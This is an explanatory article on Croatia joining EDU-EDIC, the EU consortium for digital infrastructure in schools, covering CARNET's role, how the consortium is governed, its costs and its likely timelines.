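# Croatia, CARNET and the EU consortium for digital infrastructure in schools (EDU-EDIC)

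## What Croatia joined in November 2026

The European Digital Infrastructure Consortium on Education (EDU-EDIC) is a group of eight European Union countries that plan to build and run digital services for schools together. The founders are Belgium, Croatia, Finland, France, Greece, the Netherlands, Slovenia and Spain, and the consortium has its seat in The Hague. Its announced work covers technical infrastructure, the exchange of educational data, artificial intelligence (AI) for teaching and learning, and support for companies that make educational technology (EdTech). The Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET), a public institution, already runs much of the digital infrastructure that Croatian schools use. Anything the consortium builds that reaches those schools will therefore probably do so through CARNET.

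The "EDIC" in EDU-EDIC stands for European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal person that the European Commission, the EU's executive, sets up by decision after at least three member states apply for it. According to the European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)*, this legal form is meant to help several countries start joint projects more quickly and simply. EDU-EDIC has well over the minimum number of members, but 19 EU countries, including Germany, Italy and Poland, are outside it. Of Croatia's two EU land neighbours, Slovenia is a founder and Hungary is not, which could matter once the consortium starts working on moving pupils' records across borders.

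### From the decision to the launch

The Commission adopted the founding act, Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2413, on 3 November 2026, and the EU's Official Journal published it on 4 November. Both dates appear in the decision's official title and publication reference, which the University of Valencia's European documentation centre reproduces in InfoEUROPA's *Decisión Consorcio de Infraestructuras Digitales Europeas para la Educación* (2026). The European Commission's news article of 20 November, *Member States join forces to develop sovereign digital infrastructure on education*, dates the decision to 4 November, probably because the publication date was mistaken for the adoption date. The official title is the better authority for the adoption date.

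On 5 November, tportal's *Hrvatska s još sedam država pokrenula važan projekt* (2026), a news report written with the Croatian agency Hina, put the protection of pupils' data in its headline and described the Netherlands as the leader of the consortium. It also reported that other EU countries may join later as members or as observers, which follow the work without full membership. *Technologie im Bildungswesen*, published the same day by Belgium's German-language public broadcaster BRF, reported that the participating countries hope pooling their resources will bring financial advantages and a stronger position in public tenders.

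The timing was deliberate, since on 5 November the Commission also presented a wider Education and Skills Package that included the consortium. EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026) lists the other items, including partnerships between schools in different countries and a certificate in AI literacy that the Commission wants to pilot from the school year 2027/28. These are separate from EDU-EDIC. The certificate is the Commission's own plan and does not depend on whether a country has joined the consortium.

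The public launch followed on Friday, 20 November. The Spanish news agency EFE reported it that day in a dispatch that the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color published as *Bruselas y 8 países de la UE lanzan un consorcio de servicios* (2026). The Dutch government wrote to its parliament about the founding on the same date. The launch had no legal effect, because an EDIC comes into being through the Commission's decision, which was by then more than two weeks old. In her statement for the launch, Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights and skills, recalled that the Commission had already announced the consortium together with the education package, and she presented the day as a renewed commitment.

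Mînzatu's statement is one of two in the European Commission's press release for the event, *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education*. She wanted education to be ready for AI and said countries would pool expertise in cloud infrastructure, AI, secure data exchange and the EdTech sector. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, security and democracy, emphasised control. She called education "one of our most sensitive and strategic sectors" and argued that Europe must be able to rely on digital solutions that reflect its own values. Judith Tielen, the Dutch minister for primary and secondary education, spoke more from a school's point of view. She said that new software arrives faster than schools can keep up with, and that they should still be able to count on their classroom systems being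 safe and available.

The Dutch government's letter, republished by 1848.nl as *Oprichting EDU-EDIC, Europese samenwerking digitale autonomie in het funderend onderwijs* (2026), also opens with Tielen's concern, the knowledge that schools and teachers need to make sound choices of their own about digital tools. Its title limits the cooperation to *funderend onderwijs*, the Dutch term for primary and secondary education. tportal, by contrast, wrote of protecting the data of both pupils and university students, and the Commission uses the looser phrase "schools, teachers and learners". Schools are plainly the core of the project, but how far it will extend to universities is less clear. This matters in practice for Croatia because CARNET serves both.

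### Outside suppliers and systems that do not connect

In its news article, the Commission bases the case for the consortium on two problems, which it describes briefly and without figures. Digital education in Europe increasingly relies on technology and services from providers outside the EU, and national systems differ so much that countries find it hard to share resources, exchange data securely or adopt a common solution.

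The Commission's answer to the first problem is technological sovereignty, the EU's aim of not depending on outside suppliers for technology it considers essential. In Croatia, for example, the first service on CARNET's list for pupils is Office365 Edu, the education version of Microsoft's office software. Microsoft, an American company, decides how the product develops and on what terms schools can use it. A Croatian school can use the software for years without trouble, but the dependence would matter if Microsoft raised the price, withdrew a feature or changed how it handles pupils' data, and no other product could replace it at short notice.

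Interoperability addresses the second problem by letting separate systems exchange and use data without anyone having to convert it by hand. Within Croatia, pupils and teachers already have something similar in their electronic identity, which a directory administrator at the school opens in a system called AAI@EduHr. As CARNET's *Individuals* explains, this one identity serves for authentication (checking who the user is) and authorisation (checking what the user may do) across various CARNET services, so a pupil does not need a new account for each. If a pupil's family moves from Rijeka to Ljubljana, and the Slovenian school's software can neither recognise the Croatian identity nor read the Croatian record, somebody has to open a new account and type the record in again. Common standards between the two countries would remove that work.

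A country can achieve either aim without the other, though the Commission tends to mention them together. If every school in Europe used the same American platform, exchanging data would be easy, but Europe would be as dependent on foreign technology as ever. Eight countries that each built their own system would have sovereignty, but might still be unable to transfer a pupil's grades between them. Some choices that help with one aim could even hurt the other, and anyone judging the consortium later will have to assess the two separately.

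Money is a third motive. The Commission argues that by sharing infrastructure and investment, countries can avoid building the same thing several times and can develop tools that would be too difficult or too costly for one of them alone. The argument is strongest for the smaller members. Software takes about as much work to develop for a small country as for a large one, but Croatia and Slovenia have far fewer pupils than France over whom to spread the cost.

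### The four strands of work

What the Commission has announced so far is a set of four fields of activity:

- **Digital infrastructure:** common technical standards, shared rules for governance and secure systems that let national education systems connect across borders.
- **Data:** a European framework for educational data, with common standards and secure ways to exchange data, so that people can take their data with them and others can reuse it responsibly.
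- **AI:** help with the development, adoption and spread of trustworthy European AI tools for learners and educators.
- **Support for EdTech:** help for European providers, most of them small or very small firms, and cooperation between them, public authorities, schools, researchers and open-source communities.

The Commission's wording differs between the strands. For infrastructure and data, it writes of developing and establishing, which suggests that the consortium itself will produce standards and systems. For AI and EdTech, it writes of fostering and supporting, which a consortium could do without building any tools. EUbusiness summarised the plan more boldly, as pooling resources to "deploy trusted AI and digital services for schools", but that may not mean teachers will get an EDU-EDIC teaching assistant. The public descriptions fit a consortium that writes and runs software equally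 as well as one that sets requirements and leaves the software to companies.

The hope of a better position in public tenders, which BRF reported, is in tension with the fourth strand, which is supposed to help firms with about ten employees. Eight countries that buy together can ask for a lower price and stricter terms, but a firm that small could hardly fulfil a contract for the schools of all eight. The consortium could avoid this problem by splitting contracts into small lots or by buying components that follow a common standard. Its founders have not yet explained which approach they favour.

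Participation also seems to leave countries a good deal of freedom. The Commission says participating countries can use the future services under common rules and according to their needs, which suggests that use is optional. The announcement does not oblige Croatia to replace a national system with a shared one.

### CARNET and the Croatian membership

CARNET began in 1991 as a project of what was then the Ministry of Science and Technology, and the Croatian government formally established it in 1995, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET)*. It is a public institution that operates within the Ministry of Science, Education and Youth, according to a February 2026 entry on the platform. CARNET's *Organisation* lists the government as its founder. A Managing Council, whose members the minister appoints, represents the founder's interests.

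CARNET's users go well beyond schools. Media and Learning's *Croatian Academic and Research Network (CARNET)* describes a private network for the academic and research community and for primary and secondary education, with services for certain ministries and hospitals as well. Kupres's *EDU services* (2019), a presentation for CARNET at a workshop in Budapest, counted 600,000 pupils, students and teachers as users, and 1,800 connected institutions at 3,700 locations. On 2 December 2026, the Croatian technology site Bug.hr reported in *Predstavljeni rezultati projekta e-Sveučilišta vrijednog 84 milijuna eura* that CARNET had equipped 103 higher education institutions with network infrastructure over almost five years, in an €84 million project led by CARNET's director, Hrvoje Puljiz.

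It matters more for EDU-EDIC that Croatian schools do not buy most of these services themselves. In *NREN Offering of Educational Services* (Parić), a talk on whether research networks should buy or build what they offer, CARNET's deputy head for computing said it had more than 4,500 member institutions and stressed that they pay nothing for any service. CARNET therefore has to procure or develop each service itself, then maintain and upgrade it for as long as it lasts. If the consortium one day offers a shared service, CARNET will in practice be involved in deciding whether Croatian schools get it, whoever casts the Croatian vote in The Hague.

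The member is Croatia, not CARNET. In both of its texts of 20 November, the Commission lists countries as the founders, and the press release gives no role to any national agency. tportal also named Croatia as the founder. Croatia was likewise the applicant for two other consortia of this type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1416* (2026), which set up a consortium for cybersecurity skills, lists Croatia among the states that applied "as members". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2414* (2025), on a consortium for connected public administration, also lists it as an applicant. Saying that CARNET has joined EDU-EDIC is therefore shorthand at best. More exactly, Croatia joined, and CARNET is the obvious institution to carry out Croatia's share of the work.

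The word "obvious" is an inference, but there are decent grounds for it. CARNET has the technical staff. Its *Organization* lists ten sectors, including network infrastructure, artificial intelligence, and digital identity and communications, which together match a good part of the consortium's programme. CARNET also has some experience representing Croatia abroad. Juraj Bilić, its assistant director for AI, represents the country on a committee on AI and education at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Bug.hr's *Hrvatska dobila potpredsjednika Odbora za umjetnu inteligenciju i obrazovanje Vijeća Europe* reported in early November 2026 that the committee had elected him vice-chair.

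The Croatian government could copy that arrangement for EDU-EDIC and let someone from CARNET speak and vote on its behalf. It could just as easily keep the vote in the ministry and leave the technical work to CARNET. In that case, the people who commit Croatia to a shared system would be different from those who have to make it work in several thousand institutions.

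## How the consortium is set up and governed

Decision (EU) 2022/2481, known as the Digital Decade Decision, determines whether someone from CARNET may cast Croatia's vote. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, adopted it in December 2022. It created the EDIC as a legal form and sets the rules that all EDICs share. Its text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

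Each consortium also has its own implementing decision, by which the Commission sets it up, and its own statutes, which the founding countries write. Much of what Croatia would most like to know, such as the weight of its vote and the terms for leaving, belongs in the statutes. The founding acts of other EDICs show the usual form of these terms, but EDU-EDIC's may differ.

### From application to legal person

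Under Article 14 of the Digital Decade Decision, the applicant countries send the Commission a formal request, the proposed statutes, a technical description of the project and a declaration by the country that will host the consortium. In the declaration, the host states whether it recognises the EDIC as an international body for value added tax (VAT) and as an international organisation for excise duty. The Commission must reject an application without this declaration.

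The project must also serve the aims of the EU's Digital Decade programme. One of these is to address strategic dependencies in digital supply chains, which resembles the Commission's argument for EDU-EDIC. The law lists suggested areas for projects, including 5G corridors and blockchain services. Education is not a separate area on this list, which is reproduced in the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026). EDU-EDIC fits best under common European data infrastructure and services. However, the list is only indicative, and it also allows other projects that the programme's objectives require.

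The Commission assesses the application, and a committee of representatives from all EU countries gives an opinion under the examination procedure. A negative opinion stops the Commission from adopting its decision. Germany, Italy and Poland therefore had some say in whether the consortium was founded, although they did not join it. If the Commission rejects an application, it must explain why. The countries may still form a consortium by ordinary agreement, but without the legal status of an EDIC.

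Croatia and four other countries applied to found the cybersecurity skills consortium. The European Commission checked that the application was complete and considered the planned body's technical, financial and administrative capacity. On 30 June 2026, a little over five months after the countries applied, it adopted the decision setting up the consortium.

The date when the eight countries applied for EDU-EDIC is less clear. Decisions of this kind give the date in their opening recitals, but the European Commission's press release for the launch does not. The progress report, published on 17 June 2026 and covering the year to May, listed two applications under evaluation (for cybersecurity skills and agri-food), four more consortia in preparation and two early-stage ideas. None was for education. Unless the report left one out, the eight countries applied later and the Commission approved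 their application within about five months.

That would be quick, but not a record. Four countries applied for a consortium on digital commons (shared resources such as open-source software) on 8 July 2025, and the European Commission set it up less than four months later, on 29 October, through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025). The agri-food consortium took almost seven months, from 13 February to 8 September 2026, according to the Spanish text of the decision, the European Commission's *Decisión de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1978 de la Comisión* (2026). The public administration consortium took almost a year. If the Commission took at least as long over EDU-EDIC as it did over digital commons, the eight countries applied in June or the first half of July 2026.

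An EDIC becomes a legal person on the day its implementing decision enters into force. For the cybersecurity consortium, the Commission chose the day of publication because it considered the start urgent. With the same clause, EDU-EDIC would have existed since 4 November 2026. Without a clause on the date, the decision would enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, the default in the EU treaties, and the consortium would have come into being on 24 November, four days after its launch.

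From that day, an EDIC can own property (including software), sign contracts and go to court in its own name in every EU country. A Croatian software firm could therefore sign a contract with EDU-EDIC itself, without needing signatures from eight ministries.

As the host country, the Netherlands must contribute to the consortium, because an EDIC may have its seat only in a member country that does so. Dutch law applies to matters that EU law does not cover, and it determines which courts hear disputes between the members, or between the consortium and a supplier. Dutch insolvency rules would apply if the consortium could not pay its debts. Host countries tend to grant only narrow tax privileges. For example, the cybersecurity consortium, which has its seat in Athens, is exempt from VAT only on purchases above €300 for its official, non-economic work.

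Hosting the consortium does not by itself give a country extra votes. The Commission's progress report lists having one country lead the setup and running of an EDIC as one of its advantages. But the Digital Decade Decision does not create a formal role for a lead country, so any special Dutch powers would have to come from the statutes.

### The assembly, the director and the votes

Every EDIC has an assembly of members and a director. The assembly has full decision-making powers, which include adopting the budget. It also appoints the director, who runs the consortium and is its legal representative.

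Every EU country that joins as a member has voting rights, but the law does not say how many votes each one gets. A consortium's statutes set how votes are calculated and which decisions need a qualified majority, according to *European Digital Infrastructure Consortia (EDIC)*, a 2023 presentation at the European Open Science Cloud (EOSC) Symposium.

The voting method matters a lot for a small country. With one vote per country, Croatia would have an eighth of the votes, as many as France. If votes were proportional to contributions and Croatia paid, say, 3% of the budget, it would have 3% of the votes, and two or three large members could outvote all the others. Qualified majorities give small countries some protection. If a decision needed the support of two thirds of the members, six of the eight would have to agree, so Croatia could block it with two allies.

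Anyone who wants to know the weight of Croatia's vote will probably need the full statutes of EDU-EDIC, because the annex to Decision 2026/2413 in the Official Journal is unlikely to give it. The Commission has to annex only the "essential elements" of the statutes to its decision, which are the name and seat, the duration and winding-up procedure, the liability rules and the host's tax declaration. The annex to the cybersecurity decision contains exactly these. It cites the articles of the statutes on how the assembly decides on winding up and on annual contributions, but it reproduces neither.

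The assembly's later work should be easier to follow, because an EDIC must publish its assembly's decisions within 15 days, and an activity report and a financial report every year.

The Commission takes part in the assembly's discussions but has no vote. It can veto only decisions about actions that receive money from a centrally managed EU programme, meaning one that the Commission runs itself. For example, if EDU-EDIC used a Digital Europe Programme grant to test AI tutors and its members' contributions to pay for a common format for school records, the Commission could veto decisions about the tutors but not about the format.

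The Commission has more influence over changes to the statutes. Members who want to change the seat, the duration or any other essential element must go through the whole approval procedure again. They must send any other amendment to the Commission within ten days of adopting it. The Commission then has 60 days to object, and it must show that the amendment breaches the Digital Decade Decision. It could stop the members from giving observers a vote, for example, but it could not block a new voting formula merely because it preferred the old one.

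### Who represents Croatia, and who represents Belgium

Under Article 13 of the Digital Decade Decision, a country may let one or more public entities represent it "as regards the exercise of specified rights and the discharge of specified obligations". Regions and private bodies with a public service mission qualify. CARNET is a public institution, so it qualifies too.

The word "specified" means that Croatia could divide its role between the ministry and CARNET. The government could let CARNET vote on technical standards and supply engineers as part of Croatia's contribution, while the ministry kept the vote on the budget. In practice, the two votes would be hard to separate, because a technical standard often determines what a country has to spend later. For example, if CARNET voted for a new format for pupil records, the ministry might have to pay for converting the old ones.

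Croatia would remain the member whichever body represented it. The statutes must also include a procedure for changing representation, so the government could later switch to another body without giving up its membership.

A separate rule allows public or private bodies to become members themselves if the statutes permit it. CARNET could then sit in the assembly alongside Croatia, although EU countries must together always hold the majority of votes. EDU-EDIC appears to have started without such members, since all its founders are countries.

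Representation is harder for Belgium because the Flemish, French and German-speaking Communities, not the federal government, run its schools, and each has its own education minister. The Commission lists the member only as Belgium, and BRF reported that "Belgium" was taking part without saying which authority would take the seat.

Belgium has taken part in other consortia in different ways. According to the European Commission's progress report, the country is a member of the EDICs for blockchain services and for digital models of cities. In the EDIC for language technologies, Belgium is only an observer, while the Region of Flanders has been a full member since March 2025. Flanders also planned to join the agri-food consortium in its own name.

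Belgium as a whole appears to be the member of EDU-EDIC. Its three Communities would then have to agree on a common position or, as Article 13 permits, divide the rights and duties of membership between them. Until Belgium makes its arrangement public, a Belgian vote for a common standard will not show that schools in all three Communities will use it.

### Joining, leaving and liability

The consortium's statutes give other EU countries the right to join later, tportal reported. The Digital Decade Decision requires this of every EDIC. The terms for joining must be fair and reasonable, and a new member has to contribute and gets a vote. An observer only has to notify the consortium, and doesn't contribute or vote.

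The existing members cannot keep a new country out. Germany, for example, joined the EDIC for digital city models in February 2026, two years after the Commission set it up. The EOSC Symposium presentation called the lack of a veto an important advantage over another EU format, the "important project of common European interest", through which countries jointly subsidise large industrial projects.

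If more countries joined, Croatia would share the costs with more members, and a common format for school records is more useful the more countries adopt it. But if each country had one vote and seven more joined, Croatia's share of the votes would fall from an eighth to a fifteenth.

An EDIC may also admit some non-EU countries if its statutes allow it. Ukraine, for example, is a member of the public administration consortium, as is Croatia. The EDU-EDIC announcements mention only EU countries. Wider membership could interest Croatia in particular, because its longest land border is with Bosnia and Herzegovina, a non-EU country.

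The law covers leaving in much less detail. It sets no notice period and no rule on what a departing country still owes. The statutes must include a procedure for changes in membership, which should cover departures, and must settle who owns the infrastructure and the intellectual property. Ownership could matter more to Croatia. If Croatia left after CARNET had moved a national service onto shared software, it would need either the right to keep using that software or enough time to replace it.

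An EDIC must have at least three EU countries as members, so EDU-EDIC would still meet the legal minimum if five of its eight founders left.

The members can also end a consortium together. The cybersecurity skills consortium runs for ten years at first, and its assembly may extend that period or wind the consortium up early. To wind it up, the members first pay the debts, then either divide the remaining assets in proportion to their total contributions or transfer them to another body that continues the work.

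An EDIC is liable for its own debts, and the EU is not. Each member's liability is limited to its contributions, unless the members agree in the statutes to take on more. The founders of the cybersecurity consortium kept this limit. If EDU-EDIC's founders did the same and the consortium collapsed with unpaid debts, Croatia would lose what it had contributed but owe the creditors nothing more.

The limit applies only to the consortium's debts. If CARNET made a serious mistake while running a shared service for Croatian schools, those affected could still bring a claim against CARNET.

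### What the consortium cannot decide

Neither the assembly nor the director can tell a Croatian school which software to use. Under Article 165 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, member countries are responsible for what their schools teach and how they organise education. The EU may support them but may not harmonise their laws in this field. An EDIC can adopt a budget and sign contracts, but unlike the EU institutions, it cannot make law.

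The assembly can bind Croatia as a member, for example to pay its contribution, but it has no such power over Croatia's school system. Suppose the assembly agreed on a common format for school records and the director hired a company to write the software. Before a teacher in Osijek could use it, the Croatian ministry would have to adopt it, and CARNET would have to connect it to e-Dnevnik, the electronic class register. The government might have to change the rules on which data schools keep. Croatia could refuse at any of these steps.

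Because each member can choose whether to use a service, the consortium could build a good one that only three of its eight members adopt. If the statutes let a majority approve the budget, Croatia could also end up helping to pay for a service that it voted against and does not use.

Countries that adopt a service will have less freedom, because the common rules the European Commission mentioned will apply to them. For example, Croatia could probably decline a shared login system, but if it joined, it could hardly ignore the system's security requirements.

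Who decides whether to adopt a service will also differ between countries. In the letter republished by 1848.nl, the Dutch government assumes that schools choose for themselves, so the consortium might have to persuade them one by one. Croatian schools get most such services from CARNET, so a single decision in Zagreb could bring a new service to most of them. But if the ministry or CARNET decided against it, an individual school would probably have no way to get the service on its own.

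## What it will cost and how soon it could deliver

Membership obliges Croatia to contribute to EDU-EDIC, but the amount does not appear to be public. The European Commission's press release for the launch contains no budget for the consortium or for any country. Any figures the founders have published are most likely in the Dutch government's letter of 20 November or the full statutes. Otherwise, the first firm numbers will probably come when the assembly adopts a budget.

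On 2 July 2026 the Dutch education ministers sent parliament a letter about reducing schools' dependence on foreign technology firms, *Digitale leermiddelen* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), which lists the planned education consortium among the government's initiatives. Officials had advised them to sign the letter in a memo of 8 June. According to that memo, *Kamerbrief versterken digitale autonomie in het onderwijs* (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, 2026), all the initiatives in the letter already had funding. The Netherlands therefore seems to have planned to pay for at least the first steps out of existing budgets, though the memo gives no amount for the consortium.

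### Contributions, grants and fees

According to the European Commission, an EDIC is funded mainly by its members' contributions, which EU and national grants can supplement. Members can contribute in cash or in kind. An in-kind contribution from Croatia would probably come from CARNET, for example as server capacity or two developers' working time. This would avoid a cash payment from the state budget, but the developers would have less time for Croatia's own systems. The members would also have to agree on how to value such work. If they valued it at salary cost, Croatia would get less credit for a year of programming than the Netherlands would, because Croatian salaries are lower.

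Fees could also help fund EDU-EDIC. EDICs may do business if it helps them reach their aims, according to *DC-edic as an anchor for digital commons stewardship* (Singh and Warso, 2026), a policy brief for the think tank Open Future. EBRAINS, a European brain research network that hopes to become an EDIC, plans to combine countries' contributions with EU grants, membership fees and income from industry. EDU-EDIC could charge countries for each service they use, so that Croatia would not pay for services it had declined. Croatian schools pay nothing for CARNET's services, so a user fee would probably fall on CARNET or the ministry.

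The best available comparison for EDU-EDIC's budget is the digital commons consortium. Singh and Warso put that consortium's expected budget for the initial phase at about €5.3 million, with some €2.5 million coming from the EU and €2.8 million from the members. If EDU-EDIC's eight members had to raise the same €2.8 million in equal parts, Croatia would pay €350,000. If they paid by population, Croatia, with a little over 2% of the eight countries' inhabitants, would pay about €65,000. These sums are only illustrations, since nobody has said that EDU-EDIC will have a similar budget or use either formula. They also leave out what CARNET would spend on connecting Croatian systems to a shared service.

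A budget of that size pays for coordination but little software. For 2028 to 2034, Singh and Warso recommend at least €4 million a year for the digital commons consortium to cover coordination, governance and standards. They expect larger EU funds to pay for the infrastructure itself. Open Future campaigns for digital commons, so the €4 million is partly a request, but a small office with separately funded projects is probably realistic for EDU-EDIC too.

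Dutch spending indicates what the projects themselves can cost. A national programme to digitalise education has a budget of €603 million, the Dutch IT magazine Computable reported. The institutions supply €40 million of that in kind, and €560 million comes from a national growth fund, three quarters of it conditional. Dutch colleges and universities recently added €5 million of their own to develop and expand EduGenAI, a single AI service for students and teachers. That €5 million is nearly as much as the digital commons consortium's whole initial budget. With a budget similar to that consortium's, EDU-EDIC could write standards and run pilots, but it could not replace the school systems of eight countries.

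### What the EU might add

EU grants could make up much of the difference. ALT-EDIC, the consortium for language technologies, coordinates or takes part in four large projects under the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's funding programme for digital technology. EDU-EDIC could also seek grants from the programme, but the Commission's right of veto would then apply to the work those grants paid for.

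The EU's current long-term budget ends in 2027, when EDU-EDIC may only just have found a director. Most of its large grants would therefore have to come from the budget for 2028 to 2034. The proposal for the European Competitiveness Fund, one of the main funds in that budget, recognises EDICs as a way to channel support for digital infrastructure. This would make EDU-EDIC eligible for money but would not reserve any for schools.

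The Commission has also offered €1 million for a hub to support EDICs, with applications due by 1 October 2026, according to a summary on the funding site fundsforNGOs. The hub is meant to give countries and consortia legal, operational and strategic advice, and to help prepare new EDICs. The money will go to whoever runs the hub, so EDU-EDIC may get useful help with its internal rules or contracts, but it should not count on the hub to pay for any of its services.

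### How long a director could take

A consortium can exist in law before it has staff. Three earlier EDICs took between 5 and 21 months from their founding decision to appoint a director. The date for digital commons comes from *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026), a press release from the French government's digital office, the Direction interministérielle du numérique. The other dates come from the European Commission's progress report. The last column adds each interval to 3 November 2026, the date of EDU-EDIC's founding decision.

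| Consortium | Founding decision | Milestone | Time taken | Same interval for EDU-EDIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital commons | 29 October 2025 | Director started, 1 April 2026 | 5 months | April 2027 |
| ALT-EDIC (language technologies) | 7 February 2024 | Fully operational, January 2025 | 11 months | October 2027 |
| EUROPEUM (blockchain services) | 21 May 2024 | Director started, October 2025 | 17 months | April 2028 |
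| CitiVERSE (digital models of cities) | 7 February 2024 | Director appointed, November 2025 | 21 months | August 2028 |

ALT-EDIC reached a different milestone, so it does not count towards the range for a director, which runs from April 2027 to August 2028.

EDU-EDIC could easily get its director outside this range. If it and the three consortia with directors differ only by chance, it is equally likely to be the fastest, second, third or slowest of the four to get one. That gives it a one in four chance of getting a director before April 2027 and a one in four chance of waiting beyond August 2028, so the chance of a date outside the range is 50%.

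The comparison also leaves out consortia that are still waiting for a director, which could make the process look faster than it is. The Commission set up the public administration consortium in December 2025, but its progress report, which runs to May 2026, mentions no director. If there was none by then, that consortium had already waited about as long as the digital commons consortium did.

A director still seems somewhat more likely in 2027 than in 2028. The two slow cases date from 2024, when nobody had set up an EDIC before. The fast one is the most recent, and a senior Dutch official chairs its assembly, so the Dutch government has recent practice in starting such a body. The Netherlands and France are founders of both that EDIC and EDU-EDIC.

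CitiVERSE's members held their first assembly ten months after the founding decision. The legal formalities took another three months, and it got a director eight months after that. If EDU-EDIC's assembly meets in early 2027 and advertises the director's post, the slowest outcome in the table will become much less likely.

### What the earlier consortia have delivered

EUROPEUM has produced the clearest result so far. By the end of March 2026, 22 months after its founding, it had taken over the European Blockchain Services Infrastructure from the Commission, with regular operation scheduled to start the following quarter. The transfer took less than six months once EUROPEUM had a director, but the system already existed. ALT-EDIC is preparing a similar takeover of a platform for exchanging language data, planned for early 2027.

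The launch press release for EDU-EDIC mentions no finished EU service for schools that the consortium could take over. The consortium could save time by starting from a national service instead. In their July letter, the Dutch ministers described the consortium as a great opportunity to expand national initiatives to the European level. However, a service designed for Dutch schools might need considerable changes before it suited Croatian ones.

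The Digital Commons consortium shows that a young consortium can start projects before it has many staff. When its director began work, the Direction interministérielle du numérique announced a 100-day challenge to build open-source components and a pilot of a European fund for open-source software. An existing German agency supplies the expertise and much of the capacity for the pilot. By 2027 the consortium is supposed to open an advice centre, hold a forum and publish an annual report. These services are useful, but none is a large computer system. For CitiVERSE, the Commission's report mostly describes aims.

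If EDU-EDIC took 22 months to take over a working service, as EUROPEUM did, it would have one in September 2028, at the start of the Croatian school year. Schools would then still have to adopt it, which Dutch experience suggests can take years even within one country. The login service eduID is already available to every Dutch institution of vocational and higher education, but their deadline for all of them to use it is 2031. A new shared enrolment service is planned to be ready in 2028 and in use at 85% of institutions by 2031.

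Croatia might move faster, because CARNET could introduce a service for most schools at once. A pilot in some schools in 2028 is plausible. Everyday use across the country before 2030 would be quick compared with these examples.

### Croatia's other consortia

Croatia already belongs to four consortia like EDU-EDIC, the European Commission reports: ALT-EDIC, CitiVERSE, EUROPEUM and the public administration consortium. It also applied to join the consortia for cybersecurity skills and agri-food, which the Commission has since set up. Of the seven earlier EDICs, Croatia has stayed out of only the one for digital commons. In 2023, Croatia and eight other countries put forward a first draft for a consortium on genomic data.

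Croatia's officials should therefore know how an EDIC works, but each of the seven consortia, including EDU-EDIC, adds an assembly to attend, documents to read and a contribution to pay. France can spread this work over a much larger administration.

Some of the consortia also plan closely related work. The consortium for public administration is working on a secure network for exchanging data across borders and on uses of the EU's digital identity wallet, an app that lets people prove who they are and share documents. If EDU-EDIC could reuse that network for school data, Croatia would not have to pay for two networks. Singh and Warso name overlap with existing national and EU initiatives as a risk for digital commons, and EDU-EDIC faces the same risk.

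### Does pooling save money?

The Dutch ministers expect economies of scale from services that schools organise together. Neither they nor the European Commission give a figure, and no EDIC has existed long enough to produce a measured saving. The case for pooling therefore depends mostly on the economics of software.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a service would cost Croatia €4 million to develop alone. Eight countries develop it together, and the extra meetings and requirements raise the total to €6 million. Divided equally, that is €750,000 each. Croatia then spends another €1 million translating the service and connecting it to its own systems. It pays €1.75 million in all, €2.25 million less than it would have paid alone.

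The result changes if Croatia already has a working service, because it has then already spent the €4 million and joining could save only on upkeep. If the shared version were €300,000 a year cheaper to run, Croatia would need almost six years to recover its €1.75 million. Through CARNET, Croatia has already made some of the savings still available to a country whose schools each buy their own software.

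The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap also warned in its letter that moving to another system takes a large investment and a lot of staff time for training. It put the digital spending of Dutch institutions at 5 to 8% of their budgets. At that rate, a school with a budget of €2 million would spend €100,000 to €160,000 a year. Saving a tenth of that would give it €10,000 to €16,000, which a few days of training for all its teachers could easily use up.

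Countries can spend years coordinating before they have anything to share. Those behind the genomic data consortium chose the EDIC form in March 2023, but their task force did not finish the application until February 2026. The Netherlands, Finland and Germany gave the Commission advance notice of a mobility and logistics consortium in June 2023 and had still not submitted the formal application three years later. Civil servants worked on both projects throughout, but no consortium's budget includes their salaries.

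EDU-EDIC has avoided that delay so far. Dutch officials and education organisations held exploratory talks with the Commission from March to May 2026, and the consortium was legally established before the end of the year. It may have moved quickly partly because the founders had little to settle in advance. They could agree to develop common standards without choosing one, and choosing one may take longer than setting up the consortium did.

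Pooling work through EDU-EDIC is most likely to be worthwhile where Croatia has no system of its own to replace. Checking whether an AI tutor is accurate and safe is a good candidate. Much of that work would be the same in all eight countries, so one thorough test could replace most of the work in eight separate ones, and CARNET would only have to add checks in Croatian and against the Croatian curriculum.

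## The school systems CARNET already runs, and the 2026 data leak

Croatia has few such gaps in the everyday running of its schools. Teachers enter grades in a national electronic register, parents read them in an app, and pupils use one account for much of what they do online. CARNET develops or hosts most of these systems. In its annual report for 2025, CARNET (2026) reported more than 240 staff in eight cities. CARNET's *Plan rada 2026* (2026), its work plan for the year, lists more than 4,300 institutions on its network. With about 18 institutions per employee, CARNET relies on outside companies for part of the work.

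CARNET can also manage large projects. Bug.hr reported that CARNET's €84 million programme for universities reached 286 sites and 90% of Croatia's public higher education institutions. Its programme for schools cost more than twice as much.

### Networks and equipment from e-Schools

Most of the digital equipment in Croatian schools came from that programme, e-Schools (e-Škole). CARNET piloted it in 151 schools between 2015 and 2018 for about €40 million, then spent about €175 million extending it to nearly all the other schools by 2023. EU funds covered most of both sums. Schools received wired and wireless networks, computers for teachers and equipment for some classrooms, and CARNET trained their staff.

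CARNET judged the results mainly by each school's "digital maturity", a rating that covers equipment, planning, staff skills and the use of technology in teaching. A school can improve its rating without its pupils learning more, so the rating is better evidence that schools could use a new digital service than that the money improved education.

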